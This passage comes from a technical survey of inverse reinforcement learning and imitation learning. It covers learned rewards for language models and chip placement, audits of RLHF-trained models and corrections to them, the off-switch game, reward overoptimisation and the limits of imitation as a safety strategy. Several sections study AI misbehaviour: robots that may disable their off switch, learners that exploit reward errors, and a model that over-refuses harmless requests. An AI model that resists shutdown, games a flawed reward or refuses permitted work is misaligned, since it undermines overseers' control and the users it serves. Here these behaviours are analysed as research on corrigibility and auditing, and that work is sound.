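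The cause of this gain is less clear. In one example, the original model fails to solve the problem and then drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained copy answers concisely. Much of the improvement may have come from suppressing such rambling. The results include neither a control run with a constant or random reward nor a comparison with sampling from the original model at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens more frequent without any training.

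In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 synthetic demonstrations, then trained each one further on a reward taken from its own probabilities. They too prove that ordinary fine-tuning matches IQ-Learn without a discount or penalty. A second theorem bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy, but it requires a strongly convex penalty, and the first result has no penalty. The second theorem also assumes an exact match, where the reward is whatever minimises the penalty. For a squared penalty, that reward is zero everywhere, regardless of the expert.

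Their main method doesn't use the read-back reward. It scores each token by

log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

where π_half is the same model saved halfway through fine-tuning. V does not appear, so this per-token score depends only on the two models' probabilities and avoids the arbitrary constants. It measures what the second half of fine-tuning made more likely, and training on it pushes the model further in that direction. In one example, a worked solution multiplied by 2.2 where it should have multiplied by 1.2, and the score was low at the wrong digit. Li, Vu and colleagues also tested two other rewards. The table gives the percentage of AlpacaEval comparisons in which GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the new model to the fine-tuned model it started from.

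| Model | Change since halfway | Read-back reward | Log-probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6 | 58.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3 | 55.0 | 46.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0 | 53.9 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7 | 63.5 | 50.6 |

A score of 50 means no improvement. The ranking was the same on two other sets of prompts. On a multi-turn test scored from 1 to 10, all four models trained on log-probability alone scored slightly lower after training than before. Li, Vu and colleagues attribute this to the length bias, because a model can raise its total log-probability by stopping early.

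The middle column is harder to explain because the read-back reward and the log-probability differ only by shaping, and the same paper proves that they give the same policy gradient on average. A gap of 8 to 13 points must therefore come from something the proof doesn't cover, such as noise in the updates, the treatment of the last token, or a halfway-model term that remained in the read-back runs. The result shows that training with V included can help, but it isn't good evidence that V contains information about what the demonstrators wanted.

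Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, removed most of the length bias by averaging log-probabilities over each response instead of summing them. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on writing samples, then trained it on this reward with new prompts. Other language models scored the writing, and eight of the nine scores rose. On six mathematics benchmarks, the average score rose from 44.1 to 48.9 for a Qwen model and from 30.9 to 31.9 for a Llama model.

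The text also became more predictable and less varied, which they call triviality bias. Their proof, which considers one token at a time, shows that without an entropy bonus, the average log-probability is highest when the learner always picks the most likely token. The objective itself causes the effect, so more careful training would not remove it.

Wang, Hou and colleagues also checked which sentences within a text receive a higher reward. A panel of three language models marked the best sentences in 10,000 outputs. The average log-probability was −1.11 in those sentences and −1.08 in the others, so the reward was slightly lower for the best sentences. When the researchers used the reward to pick out the best sentences, they found 20.7% of them.

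Their correction adds a second term to the reward:

log π_s + k(1 − π_s)^λ log(π_s / π_b)

Here π_s is the probability of the token after fine-tuning, π_b is its probability before, and k and λ are settings. The extra term favours tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, and it fades as π_s approaches 1. It raised the share of good sentences found to 35.8% and the two mathematics averages to 50.2 and 33.6. But when the term was used without log π_s, all nine writing scores were below those of the fine-tuned model.

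Both this method and the one in *Beyond Imitation* improve on plain log-probability by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. Coherent imitation does something similar with its prior policy. The extra information comes from the earlier version, so the choice of version matters. *Beyond Imitation* got its best results with a version from about halfway through fine-tuning. With a later version, the two models' probabilities were so close that little reward remained.

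### Language models trained against a discriminator

Adversarial training has been harder to apply to text. When Wulfmeier and colleagues trained T5 models with GAIL, they had to start from a model already trained by likelihood and keep a likelihood term in the loss. They found GAIL very difficult to stabilise on PaLM 2. One GAIL update of the smallest T5 model took 451 milliseconds, compared with 196 for IQ-Learn and 189 for likelihood training, and GAIL also required generating new text for its discriminator. They analysed the rewards recovered from IQ-Learn and likelihood training, but not from the discriminator.

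*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains its discriminator on examples stored over many rounds, so the discriminator may still provide some signal after the learner imitates well.

### Placing blocks on a chip

Chip design is another task with a known next state. Designers place the large blocks, such as memories, before the millions of small logic cells. These large blocks are called macros, and a program can place them one at a time on a grid. The state is the partial layout, the action is a grid square, and the next state is the same layout with one more macro in that square.

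Most reinforcement learning methods for this task reward short wiring. Human designers also care about things that are hard to put into a formula, such as regular spacing and avoiding awkward gaps. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, tried to learn a reward from finished layouts. They took 50 layouts, produced with a human expert's help, for one design in each of two benchmark families. They turned each layout into a series of steps by assuming a fixed order of placement.

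They trained IQ-Learn on these steps, computed rewards with the read-back formula, then used PPO to train a separate placement policy on those rewards. For comparison, they fitted a second reward to preferences, assuming that the expert's chosen square was better than a random legal one. The table gives results for superblue1, one of the two designs whose layouts they used to train the rewards. MaskPlace is an earlier method with the same policy network and a wirelength reward. Overflow measures wiring congestion and slack measures how far signals miss their deadlines, so values closer to zero are better for both.

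| Measure | MaskPlace | IQ-Learn reward | Preference reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire length (m) | 139.4 | 121.5 | 132.8 | 108.5 |
| Horizontal overflow (%) | 4.61 | 0.17 | 5.01 | 0.28 |
| Total slack (100,000 ns) | −3.15 | −1.72 | −1.53 | −1.29 |
| Worst slack (ns) | −77.4 | −78.0 | −59.2 | −66.5 |

The new policy improved on MaskPlace on every measure except worst slack, and came close to the expert on congestion. On seven designs from the same family that were not used to learn the reward, the IQ-Learn reward had the best average rank among five methods on five of six measures, all but worst slack. Wiring was 9% shorter on average than with MaskPlace. Of the work covered here, this is the clearest case of a read-back reward that trained a new policy and led to good results on new problems.

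Chen, Xue and colleagues also measured how often each reward scored the expert's square above random legal squares. On superblue1, the preference reward did so 100% of the time and the IQ-Learn reward 78% of the time. On superblue18, an unseen and quite different design, the rates fell to 9% and 38%. The preference reward had fitted the training layouts almost perfectly, but little of what it learned carried over.

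The length bias seen in the language models can't arise here, because every complete layout of a design contains the same number of macros. But the ambiguity in V remains, and the reward read from the Q-network is still the logarithm of IQ-Learn's own policy plus shaping. Success on new designs therefore depends on how well the Q-network generalises to unfamiliar layouts. The study does not report how well IQ-Learn's own policy, or a behaviourally cloned one, would have placed the macros. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether training a new policy on the reward achieved more than using the Q-network to place the macros directly, or by how much.

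## Inspecting and correcting an imitator that has no explicit reward

An explicit reward may be worth having even if it doesn't improve a learner's performance. People can use it to evaluate situations that never occurred, and edit it when it is wrong. A machine that is uncertain which of several rewards is right may also have a reason to let people stop it. GAIL and IQ-Learn return a policy or a Q-function, which can serve some of these purposes better than others.

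### Querying a reward about unseen situations

One argument for inspecting rewards is that they are simpler than policies. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city, and the visitor can predict the destination but not the turns. Michaud et al. expect this gap in predictability to widen, because policies become more complicated as agents become more capable, while human goals stay about as complex.

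Michaud and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the true reward on an expert's transitions, then looked for flaws in the networks. They used saliency maps to see which pixels most affected a network's output, and hand-made inputs to test guesses about what it computed. In one small grid world, the agent earned 1 for covering a goal block, which was in one of two corners. The saliency map showed that the frame before the move had little effect on the output, although the true rule uses that frame to locate the goal. They guessed that the network returned 1 whenever no goal was visible, since an agent that reaches the goal hides it. The output was close to 1 when they deleted the goal from the picture, and close to 0 when they drew two goals and put the agent on one of them, leaving the other visible.

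An object that removed goals would therefore attract a learner trained on this network. But in a version of the world with two goals, where the network's outputs were badly wrong, a policy trained on them did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Similarly, in the Atari game Seaquest, the network relied mainly on the score display, and its output became noisy when the display was removed. A policy trained on the noisy output still scored 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

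Potential shaping explains part of the difficulty, because a saliency map registers every change in the output, including changes that don't affect behaviour. In the two-state world, the true reward doesn't depend on the action but the log-probability reward does, so their maps would differ even though they produce the same policy. Michaud and colleagues suggest building new inspection methods on measures such as the EPIC distance, which ignores shaping. Their task was easier than that of most auditors, because their networks learned from the true reward rather than from behaviour. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) continues this work and notes that building rewards in a readable form instead, such as a decision tree, can reduce performance.

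The simplicity argument is weaker for a reward computed from a Q-function. That reward is the logarithm of the policy plus a shaping term, so it is usually about as complicated as the policy.

A policy still provides some information about goals. A reward is admissible here if it explains the expert's policy under the original dynamics. For two endless plans that begin in the same state, every admissible reward gives the same difference in return, because shaping adds the same amount, Φ of the starting state, to both returns. From L, staying there forever has a true return of 0, and moving to R and staying there has a true return of 1. The discounted sums of the expert's log-probabilities are −1.948 and −0.948, which also differ by 1. An auditor could therefore learn from the policy alone how much better the second plan is, even if no recording contains either plan in full.

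This works only if the policy is accurate in every state the plans pass through. In unrecorded states, the policy's probabilities are extrapolated, just as a reward network's outputs would be. If transitions are random, the auditor also needs a model of the dynamics to average over possible outcomes.

### Inferring what a finished language model was trained to do

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses, then train the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Someone who has only the finished language model can't see the reward model, but several groups have tried to infer the reward by comparing the language model's responses from before and after RLHF.

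In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) studied two small Pythia models trained with RLHF to avoid toxic text. They fitted a linear reward on top of a language model's internal representations. The reward classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 89% for the 410-million-parameter one. Much of this accuracy may come from ordinary toxicity classification, because the training pairs came from 1,500 labelled sentences that stood in for perfect demonstrations.

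Retraining with the recovered reward gave more direct evidence. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model's toxicity probability was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% after RLHF with the original reward and 6.2% after RLHF with the recovered one. For the larger model, RLHF with the original reward lowered the probability only from 23.7% to 22.2%, so there was little change in behaviour to explain.

The ambiguity also appeared in practice. Training produced 60 versions of the reward, and eight that classified about equally well scored the same text differently. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. It is less helpful in an audit, which aims to find out what one particular model was trained to do.

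Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single estimate. They start with a broad distribution over the weights of a linear reward and update it in five rounds, each with new pairs of responses. The final reward preferred the detoxified model's response in 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77% for an 8-billion-parameter one. For models trained to be helpful, the figure was about 73% at both sizes.

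Bou and colleagues then used the recovered reward for RLHF. The reward from the first round led the 1-billion-parameter model to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The variance of the reward distribution also served as a warning when they inserted irrelevant keywords. It separated outputs with the keywords from those without much better than a toxicity classifier did, scoring 0.86 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the classifier scored below 0.6.

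But a narrower distribution doesn't show that the estimate is correct, because the updates narrow it only within the family of linear rewards, which may not contain the true one. The same caution applies to *Learning from Failures*, in which Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) give extra weight to pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. They report that the resulting rewards work better for retraining than those from standard methods, and they prove that requiring a minimum gap in score on these pairs shrinks the set of rewards that fit. But the pairs were already in the data, so any reward that ranks them all correctly can meet the new requirement if we multiply it by a large enough number. The requirement therefore mostly rules out small-scale copies of rewards that remain in the set.

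The most detailed audit is by Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*. They train a separate network to pick out the one response from the finished model among several from the earlier version. The best such network computes, for each response,

log π_after(response | prompt) − log π_before(response | prompt) + a constant for the prompt

If RLHF reached its optimum, the difference between the two logarithms equals the RLHF reward divided by the penalty weight, plus another constant for each prompt. Beigi and colleagues checked the method on versions of Llama-2-7B that they had trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and original rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They also trained new policies on the recovered rewards, starting from the earlier version of the model. When GPT-4 compared responses from the new policies with those from the original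 RLHF models, it chose the new ones 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

They next split the recovered reward into readable parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Because the reward is a linear function of that activity, each feature contributes separately to the score. In a model that refused too many requests, 19 features, including ones for stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases, contributed unusually strongly to bad responses. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour to find such features, so it is of limited use against problems nobody has anticipated.

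All four studies score a whole response at once, so the shaping ambiguity shrinks to one constant per prompt, as it did for the endogenous reward. The full ambiguity returns if an auditor divides the score among tokens or studies an agent whose actions change what it sees next. The comparison in *IR³* also can't detect behavior that the two versions of the model produce equally often, because their probabilities cancel. Such an audit can reveal what RLHF added, but not a harmful habit the model already had and kept.

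### Adding a penalty to an unknown reward

If an imitator behaves badly, a person might want to discourage one behaviour and leave the rest alone. This doesn't require finding the true reward. Any admissible reward can be written as r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)], where r is the true reward. Adding a penalty c(s, a) gives

[ r(s, a) + c(s, a) ] + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

This is the corrected true reward, r + c, plus the same shaping. If the dynamics, discount and entropy weight stay the same, a new learner trained on it learns the same policy as one trained on r + c.

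Replacing entries in a reward table doesn't have this property. The table below shows how often a new learner in the two-state world heads for R after different edits to the two entries for actions taken in R. The smallest-norm reward is the one IQ-Learn selects with a vanishing penalty.

| Edit to both entries for R | True reward | Smallest-norm reward | Log-probability of the expert's action |
|---|---|---|---|
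| None | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.622 |
| Subtract 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Replace with 0 | 0.500 | 0.615 in L, 0.516 in R | 0.696 in L, 0.581 in R |
| Replace with −1 | 0.378 | 0.498 in L, 0.399 in R | 0.588 in L, 0.464 in R |

With either table, subtracting 1 from R's entries cancels the reward for being in R, so the learner has no preference between the states. Replacing R's entries with 0 has the same effect for the true reward, but not in the log-probability table, where L's entries are negative and 0 therefore makes R more attractive. The new learner moves from L to R more often than the expert did, although the edit was meant to make R neutral. This happens because the replacement removes the shaping terms from R's entries but not from L's, so the remaining terms no longer cancel.

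For the same reason, the sign of a recovered reward doesn't indicate approval or disapproval. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the reward was negative would do so at every step with the log-probability table and never with the true reward, although both tables describe the same expert. Comparing complete plans from the same starting state avoids this problem.

### Correction through a Kullback-Leibler penalty

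It isn't even necessary to write down an admissible reward. A common way to adjust a trained policy is to give it a new reward c and penalise its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original, which measures how far its action probabilities have moved. With a weight of 1 on that divergence, the learner maximises the expected discounted sum of

c(s, a) + log π_expert(a|s) − log π(a|s)

The last term averages to the entropy bonus. The remaining terms are the log-probability reward plus c, so the resulting policy is optimal for r + c. *Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) derives this from residual Q-learning, an earlier method for adding a goal to a policy whose reward is unknown. The penalty for departing from the old policy therefore makes the learner keep optimising the old reward along with c, as well as limiting how far it drifts.

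Residual Q-learning represents the change as a second Q-function, Q_R, which is added to the unknown original. It satisfies

Q_R(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[ log Σ π_expert(a′|s′) exp Q_R(s′, a′) ]

where the sum is over the next actions a′. Only the policy and the new reward appear in this equation. With a penalty of 1 on R, the solution is −0.281 for staying in L and −0.781 for moving from L to R. The difference of −0.5 exactly cancels the expert's preference for moving to R.

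A penalty's effect depends on the expert's entropy weight, α, and the weight on the divergence, β. The resulting policy is optimal for r + (α/β)c at entropy weight α. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a penalty of 1 on R acts like a penalty of 2, and the learner heads for R with probability 0.378. With β = 2, the same penalty acts like a penalty of 0.5, and the probability is 0.562. Nobody knows a human demonstrator's α, so it would be hard to choose the right penalty without checking the resulting behaviour.

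The argument also assumes that the original policy is optimal for some reward with an entropy bonus. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real policies may not be, and suggest adjusting the weights on the original policy and on the entropy separately. This kind of correction can change how often the learner takes actions that the imitator sometimes takes, but it can't teach the learner an action that the imitator never takes, because that action has a log-probability of minus infinity, which no finite bonus can offset.

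*Residual-MPPI* (2024) applied additive correction to policies learned by GAIL on four simulated robots. The customised policies did significantly better on the added objectives than the originals, although GAIL had returned no reward to edit. *MEReQ* (2024) infers the additional reward from the moments when a person intervenes, so the person doesn't have to write it, and then uses residual Q-learning to adjust the policy.

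The same calculation helps to interpret two of the repairs in *IR³*. The first retrains the finished model on the acceptable part of the recovered reward, with a divergence penalty towards that same model. This penalty preserves the old reward, so the unwanted part stays at its original strength while the acceptable part grows. The second repair also subtracts the unwanted part, which can cancel it. In the experiments, the second repair reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, compared with 10.8% for the first, and the model still refused about 91% of harmful requests. Beigi and colleagues needed an explicit reward to identify the unwanted part, but after that they could have added the penalty to any admissible reward.

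### Uncertainty as a reason to accept being stopped

A machine that is certain a single recovered reward is its goal has no reason to accept correction, and may treat a person who wants to stop it as an obstacle. One proposal is to leave the machine uncertain about the goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a game in which a human knows the reward, a robot doesn't, and the robot's payoff is the human's reward. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the main result is that performing the task as well as possible is usually not the human's optimal strategy. It can be better for the human to act in a way that teaches the robot, while the robot tries to learn. Ordinary imitation learning instead assumes that the person in the recordings took no account of the learner.

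*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies the idea to shutdown. A robot doesn't know the value, u, that an action would have for the human. It can act, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the human decide. If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. This is at least as good as acting, which is worth E[u], or switching off, and strictly better than both if u could be either positive or negative.

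Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 1 and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting is worth 0.2 on average, and waiting for a human who never errs is worth 0.6. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, waiting is worth 0.6 − ε, so the robot should wait as long as ε is below 0.4. The robot has less reason to defer as it learns. If it becomes 99% sure that the action is good, it should wait only if the human errs less than 1% of the time.

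Human error is the best-known objection. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a fully rational human never disables its switch. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and it may disable the switch even then. The proof also assumes that the human and the robot know the same prior probabilities, which the paper considers unlikely in practice. If the prior excludes what the human really wants, the robot may become confident in a different goal and stop deferring when deference is most needed.

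An off switch adds an outcome that the expert's recordings may never have included, so whether continuing is better than stopping can depend on the choice of shaping function Φ. In state R of the two-state world, the soft value of continuing is 2.948 under the true reward, 1.42 under the smallest-norm reward and 0 under the log-probability reward. If being switched off is worth 0, a learner with either of the first two rewards would keep running, and one with the third would be indifferent. All three rewards explain the recordings equally well. A learner that kept all three as possibilities could therefore remain uncertain about shutdown however many recordings it saw, while one that adopted a single reward would settle the question arbitrarily.

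### Imitators that ask for help

An imitator without a reward can also be uncertain about what the demonstrator would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action. The probabilities then sum to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking the demonstrator to act.

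Suppose an imitator in the two-state world has two plausible models of the expert. In one, the expert heads for R with probability 0.622, and in the other with probability 0.378. A cautious imitator could give each action the lower of its two probabilities. It would then head for R with probability 0.378, head for L with the same probability, and ask with the remaining probability of 0.244. Each answer is further evidence about which model is right. Once the imitator can rule one out, it copies the other and stops asking.

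Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help quickly become rare. They also prove an upper bound on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. Neither result requires the environment to reset after a mistake, which matters because one error during learning could lead somewhere the demonstrator would never have gone.

The robot in the off-switch game is uncertain whether an action is good for the human, and it defers only while it expects the human's decision to improve the outcome. The imitator is instead uncertain what the demonstrator would do, so it asks even if the demonstrator is likely to be wrong. If an off switch never appeared in the recordings, the imitator's models might disagree, and it would then ask. Otherwise, it would learn to allow or resist a shutdown according to what the demonstrator did in the recordings.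 The bound on unlikely events doesn't protect against harm that the demonstrator would probably have caused.

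## Doing better than the demonstrator, and the risk of optimising a learned reward

An imitator that copies its demonstrator perfectly also copies the mistakes, so matching an occupancy measure aims only for the demonstrator's level of performance. In the two-state world, the expert heads for R with probability 0.622 and collects 1.122 in true reward. A learner that always headed for R would collect 1.5, but GAIL would push it back towards the expert's policy because the discriminator could tell the two apart.

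A reward has no such ceiling, since it also scores behaviour that nobody demonstrated. If we freeze the true reward and drop the entropy bonus, a new learner goes to R every time. But a learner could also reach 1.5 here without any reward by always taking the expert's most frequent action, because this expert makes random mistakes and is right more often than wrong. That method fails when a demonstrator is wrong more often than right.

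### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Suppose two poor demonstrators head for R with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, and collect 0.7 and 0.9 in true reward. A maximum-entropy reward fitted to their pooled recordings would favour L, because both mostly go there. If we are also told that the second demonstrator did better, a state-only reward can match that ranking only if it scores R above L, because the second demonstrator spent more time in R. A learner that maximises such a reward collects 1.5 in true reward, more than either demonstrator.

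Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into a method called T-REX. It trains a network to score single observations and adds up the scores along each recording to get a total J. The modelled probability that recording j is better than recording i is

exp(J_j) / ( exp(J_i) + exp(J_j) )

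Training raises this probability for every pair in which j ranks above i. A reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal, but it gives every pair a probability of 0.5, so it fits the rankings poorly. T-REX then freezes the fitted reward and trains a policy on it with ordinary reinforcement learning.

For eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took 12 recordings from successive stages of an agent's training and ranked them by true score. They hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network. The table compares the best recording with the policies that T-REX and GAIL produced.

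| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. GAIL beat the average demonstration only on Space Invaders, so its scores probably reflect failed training more than the limit on how well an imitator can perform.

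The rankings supplied information that the recordings lacked. Twelve ranked recordings give 66 comparisons, all correct here because they came from the true score. When Brown and colleagues had online workers compare the recordings instead, the workers' majority choices agreed with the true ranking between 63% and 88% of the time, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games. On simulated robots, they tried ranking the recordings in the order they were made, assuming that an agent improves as it trains, and this worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases. When T-REX learned from recordings of novice human players, with true rankings, it beat the best human in three of five games.

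*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) tested how such methods perform as demonstrations get worse, training T-REX and a newer method, MinSubFI, on only the best or worst 60% to 90% of a set of demonstrations. On the pole-balancing task, both still beat the best demonstration. T-REX did exceptionally well on HalfCheetah, but on the other tasks MinSubFI tended to do better as quality fell. With human demonstrations of a lunar-landing game, the baseline methods appeared to learn nothing, while MinSubFI did clearly better.

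### A robot that outpaces its operator

A competent demonstrator may be limited by the equipment. A person who steers a robot arm with a joystick, for example, may be able to move only one axis at a time, although the arm can move them all together. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) reward the robot for progress towards the goal, so it need not copy the operator's actions. They train a network f to output δ^(T − t), with δ between 0 and 1, for the state at time t of a demonstration that ends at time T, so its output approaches 1 near the goal. The reward for a step from s to s′ is f(s′) − f(s). Without discounting, these rewards add up to the same total on every route between the same two states, but discounting gives the learner a higher return for making progress sooner.

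An earlier version of this reward taught the network to output zero for the states the learner visited, which made shortcuts look bad. Li, Jain and colleagues fill in the missing values instead. They run the network several times with random units switched off and treat a state as reliable if the outputs agree. When a stretch of the learner's path begins and ends in reliable states, they interpolate the values in between. In a small grid world where the expert could move only along rows and columns, this was the only method tested that found the diagonal shortcut.

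On a real robot arm, the new policy finished a pick-up task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 for behavioural cloning. In a simulated maze, it succeeded in every attempt, while GAIL succeeded in 69%. Beyond the demonstrations themselves, the method relies on the assumptions that every demonstration ends at the goal and that fewer steps to the goal means more progress. These assumptions suit picking up a block, but not a task such as driving considerately, which has no final state from which to count backwards.

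### What happens when optimisation goes too far

A learned reward is most reliable near the recordings it was learned from, and optimisation can move the learner away from them. In the two-state world, for example, suppose a cloned policy heads for R with probability 0.9. It stays in L on only 3% of its steps, so an error in the reward for doing so could easily go unnoticed. In this example, the learned reward is correct except that it gives 0.6 for staying in L instead of the true 0. We train the clone on this reward with a Kullback-Leibler penalty for departing from its original behaviour, and weaken the penalty step by step.

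| Penalty weight | Chance of staying in L | Return under the learned reward | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, before training | 0.10 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 1.46 | 1.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 |

As the penalty weakens, the true return improves at first because the learner stops slipping out of R. When the penalty weakens further, the learner exploits the error in L, and its true return falls below the clone's. The return under the learned reward rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that column would see no reason to stop weakening the penalty.

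T-REX's failures are consistent with this. On Hero, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and the policy trained on the learned reward scored zero. On Pong, the learned reward favoured long games with no clear winner, although the policy still slightly outscored the best demonstration. These are final scores, so they don't show whether either policy improved before it got worse. A successful policy also doesn't prove that the learned reward is good. On Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly, but the policy found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown.

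Two language-model experiments described earlier, from 2025 and 2026, are similar cases. Bou and colleagues' model wrote meaningless fragments to avoid toxic words, and the text in Wang, Hou and colleagues' experiments became more predictable. Penalties and early stopping limit such damage, but choosing how strong the penalty should be or when to stop requires some check on the true objective.

GAIL is partly protected during training, because its discriminator keeps correcting such errors, and behavioural cloning has no learned reward to exploit.

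### A wrong model of the demonstrator

A learned reward can also be wrong throughout, because inferring one from behaviour requires an assumption about how the demonstrator turns goals into actions. For example, someone in the two-state world might head for R with probability 0.378. An analyst who assumes a softmax expert concludes that R is worth 1 less than L. Another, who believes that this person systematically confuses the two directions, concludes that R is worth 1 more. Both explanations fit the recordings perfectly, so more recordings of the same kind cannot show which is right. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined this sort of ambiguity in 2018.

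If the person really wants to be in R, the consequences are as follows.

| What the developer does | Chance of heading for R | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the actions | 0.378 | 0.878 |
| Infers a reward with the softmax model, then maximises it | 0 | 0.500 |
| Infers a reward with the correct model, then maximises it | 1 | 1.500 |

Copying needs no model of the person's rationality, and it gives the middle result. The wrong model does no harm as long as the new learner keeps the same entropy bonus, because its policy then matches the recordings exactly. It does harm when the developer removes the bonus to improve performance, or when the environment changes. People have the most reason to want a reward in these situations, so this is where Skalse and Abate's warning about misspecification matters most.

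Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with a language model in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They simulated five demonstrators for arithmetic problems that required calls to software tools. Each demonstrator could use one of the five tools and wrote incorrect calls for the others. Because the demonstrators mostly made mistakes, a scoring model fitted under the maximum-entropy assumption learned to reward mistakes. It scored a fully correct answer above one with a small error only 32.3% of the time, whereas a constant reward would have achieved 50%.

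Their alternative requires an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. It considers only rewards consistent with all these limits, then selects one that separates the demonstrators as clearly as possible from a baseline known to be worse. With this method, the fully correct answer won 70.2% of the time on average. In a grid world with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one, adding demonstrators brought the recovered reward close to one under which the best policy is optimal, but barely improved the maximum-entropy reward.

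These gains depend on the limits being right. If a developer overstates how good a demonstrator is, the method can exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits when nobody knows them. They compared scores for ready-made answers but did not train the language model on the new reward, so that experiment doesn't test whether the reward would remain usable when optimised.

Real people are harder to model than these simulated demonstrators. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling human error assume a policy fixed over time. That assumption fails for someone still learning a task, whose early mistakes may then look like preferences.

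### Imitation as a safety strategy

Some researchers see it as a safety feature that imitation limits a system to its demonstrator's abilities. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced system trained by supervised learning to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had, so a system that took control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation and easy to tell from a person. They want regulators to treat such imitators differently from reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, because those agents are trained to be competent rather than to resemble people.

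Their argument covers a system trained only to imitate. If a developer clones human behaviour and then trains the clone on a reward, the training no longer aims to make it resemble people. GAIL is hard to classify, because its objective is imitation but it trains the policy by reinforcement learning on the discriminator's scores.

In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano agrees that the main advantage of a copycat is that it never does anything its user wouldn't do. But he argues that machines and people have different abilities, so exact imitation is often impossible, and the closest available imitation may be useless. He imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does when they fail. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every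 time.

By GAIL's own measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a robot that always fails is closer to the person than one that always succeeds slowly. If we treat each trial as a single outcome (fast success, slow success or failure), the divergence from the person is 0.593 for the failing robot and 0.693, the maximum, for the slow one. Behavioural cloning minimises a different divergence, which is infinite for both robots because neither can ever stack the blocks fast, so it does not favour the slow robot over the one that fails.

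Christiano considers it sensible to fall back on maximising either an inferred reward or a rater's score for each action. The robot would then stack the blocks, but the risk of optimising a flawed score would return. He also suggests recording a person who already has help from a simpler AI system, so that the demonstrations are worth copying. The joystick experiment is a mild version of the same problem, except that the robot could do better than the person. The reward worked there because the goal was easy to define.

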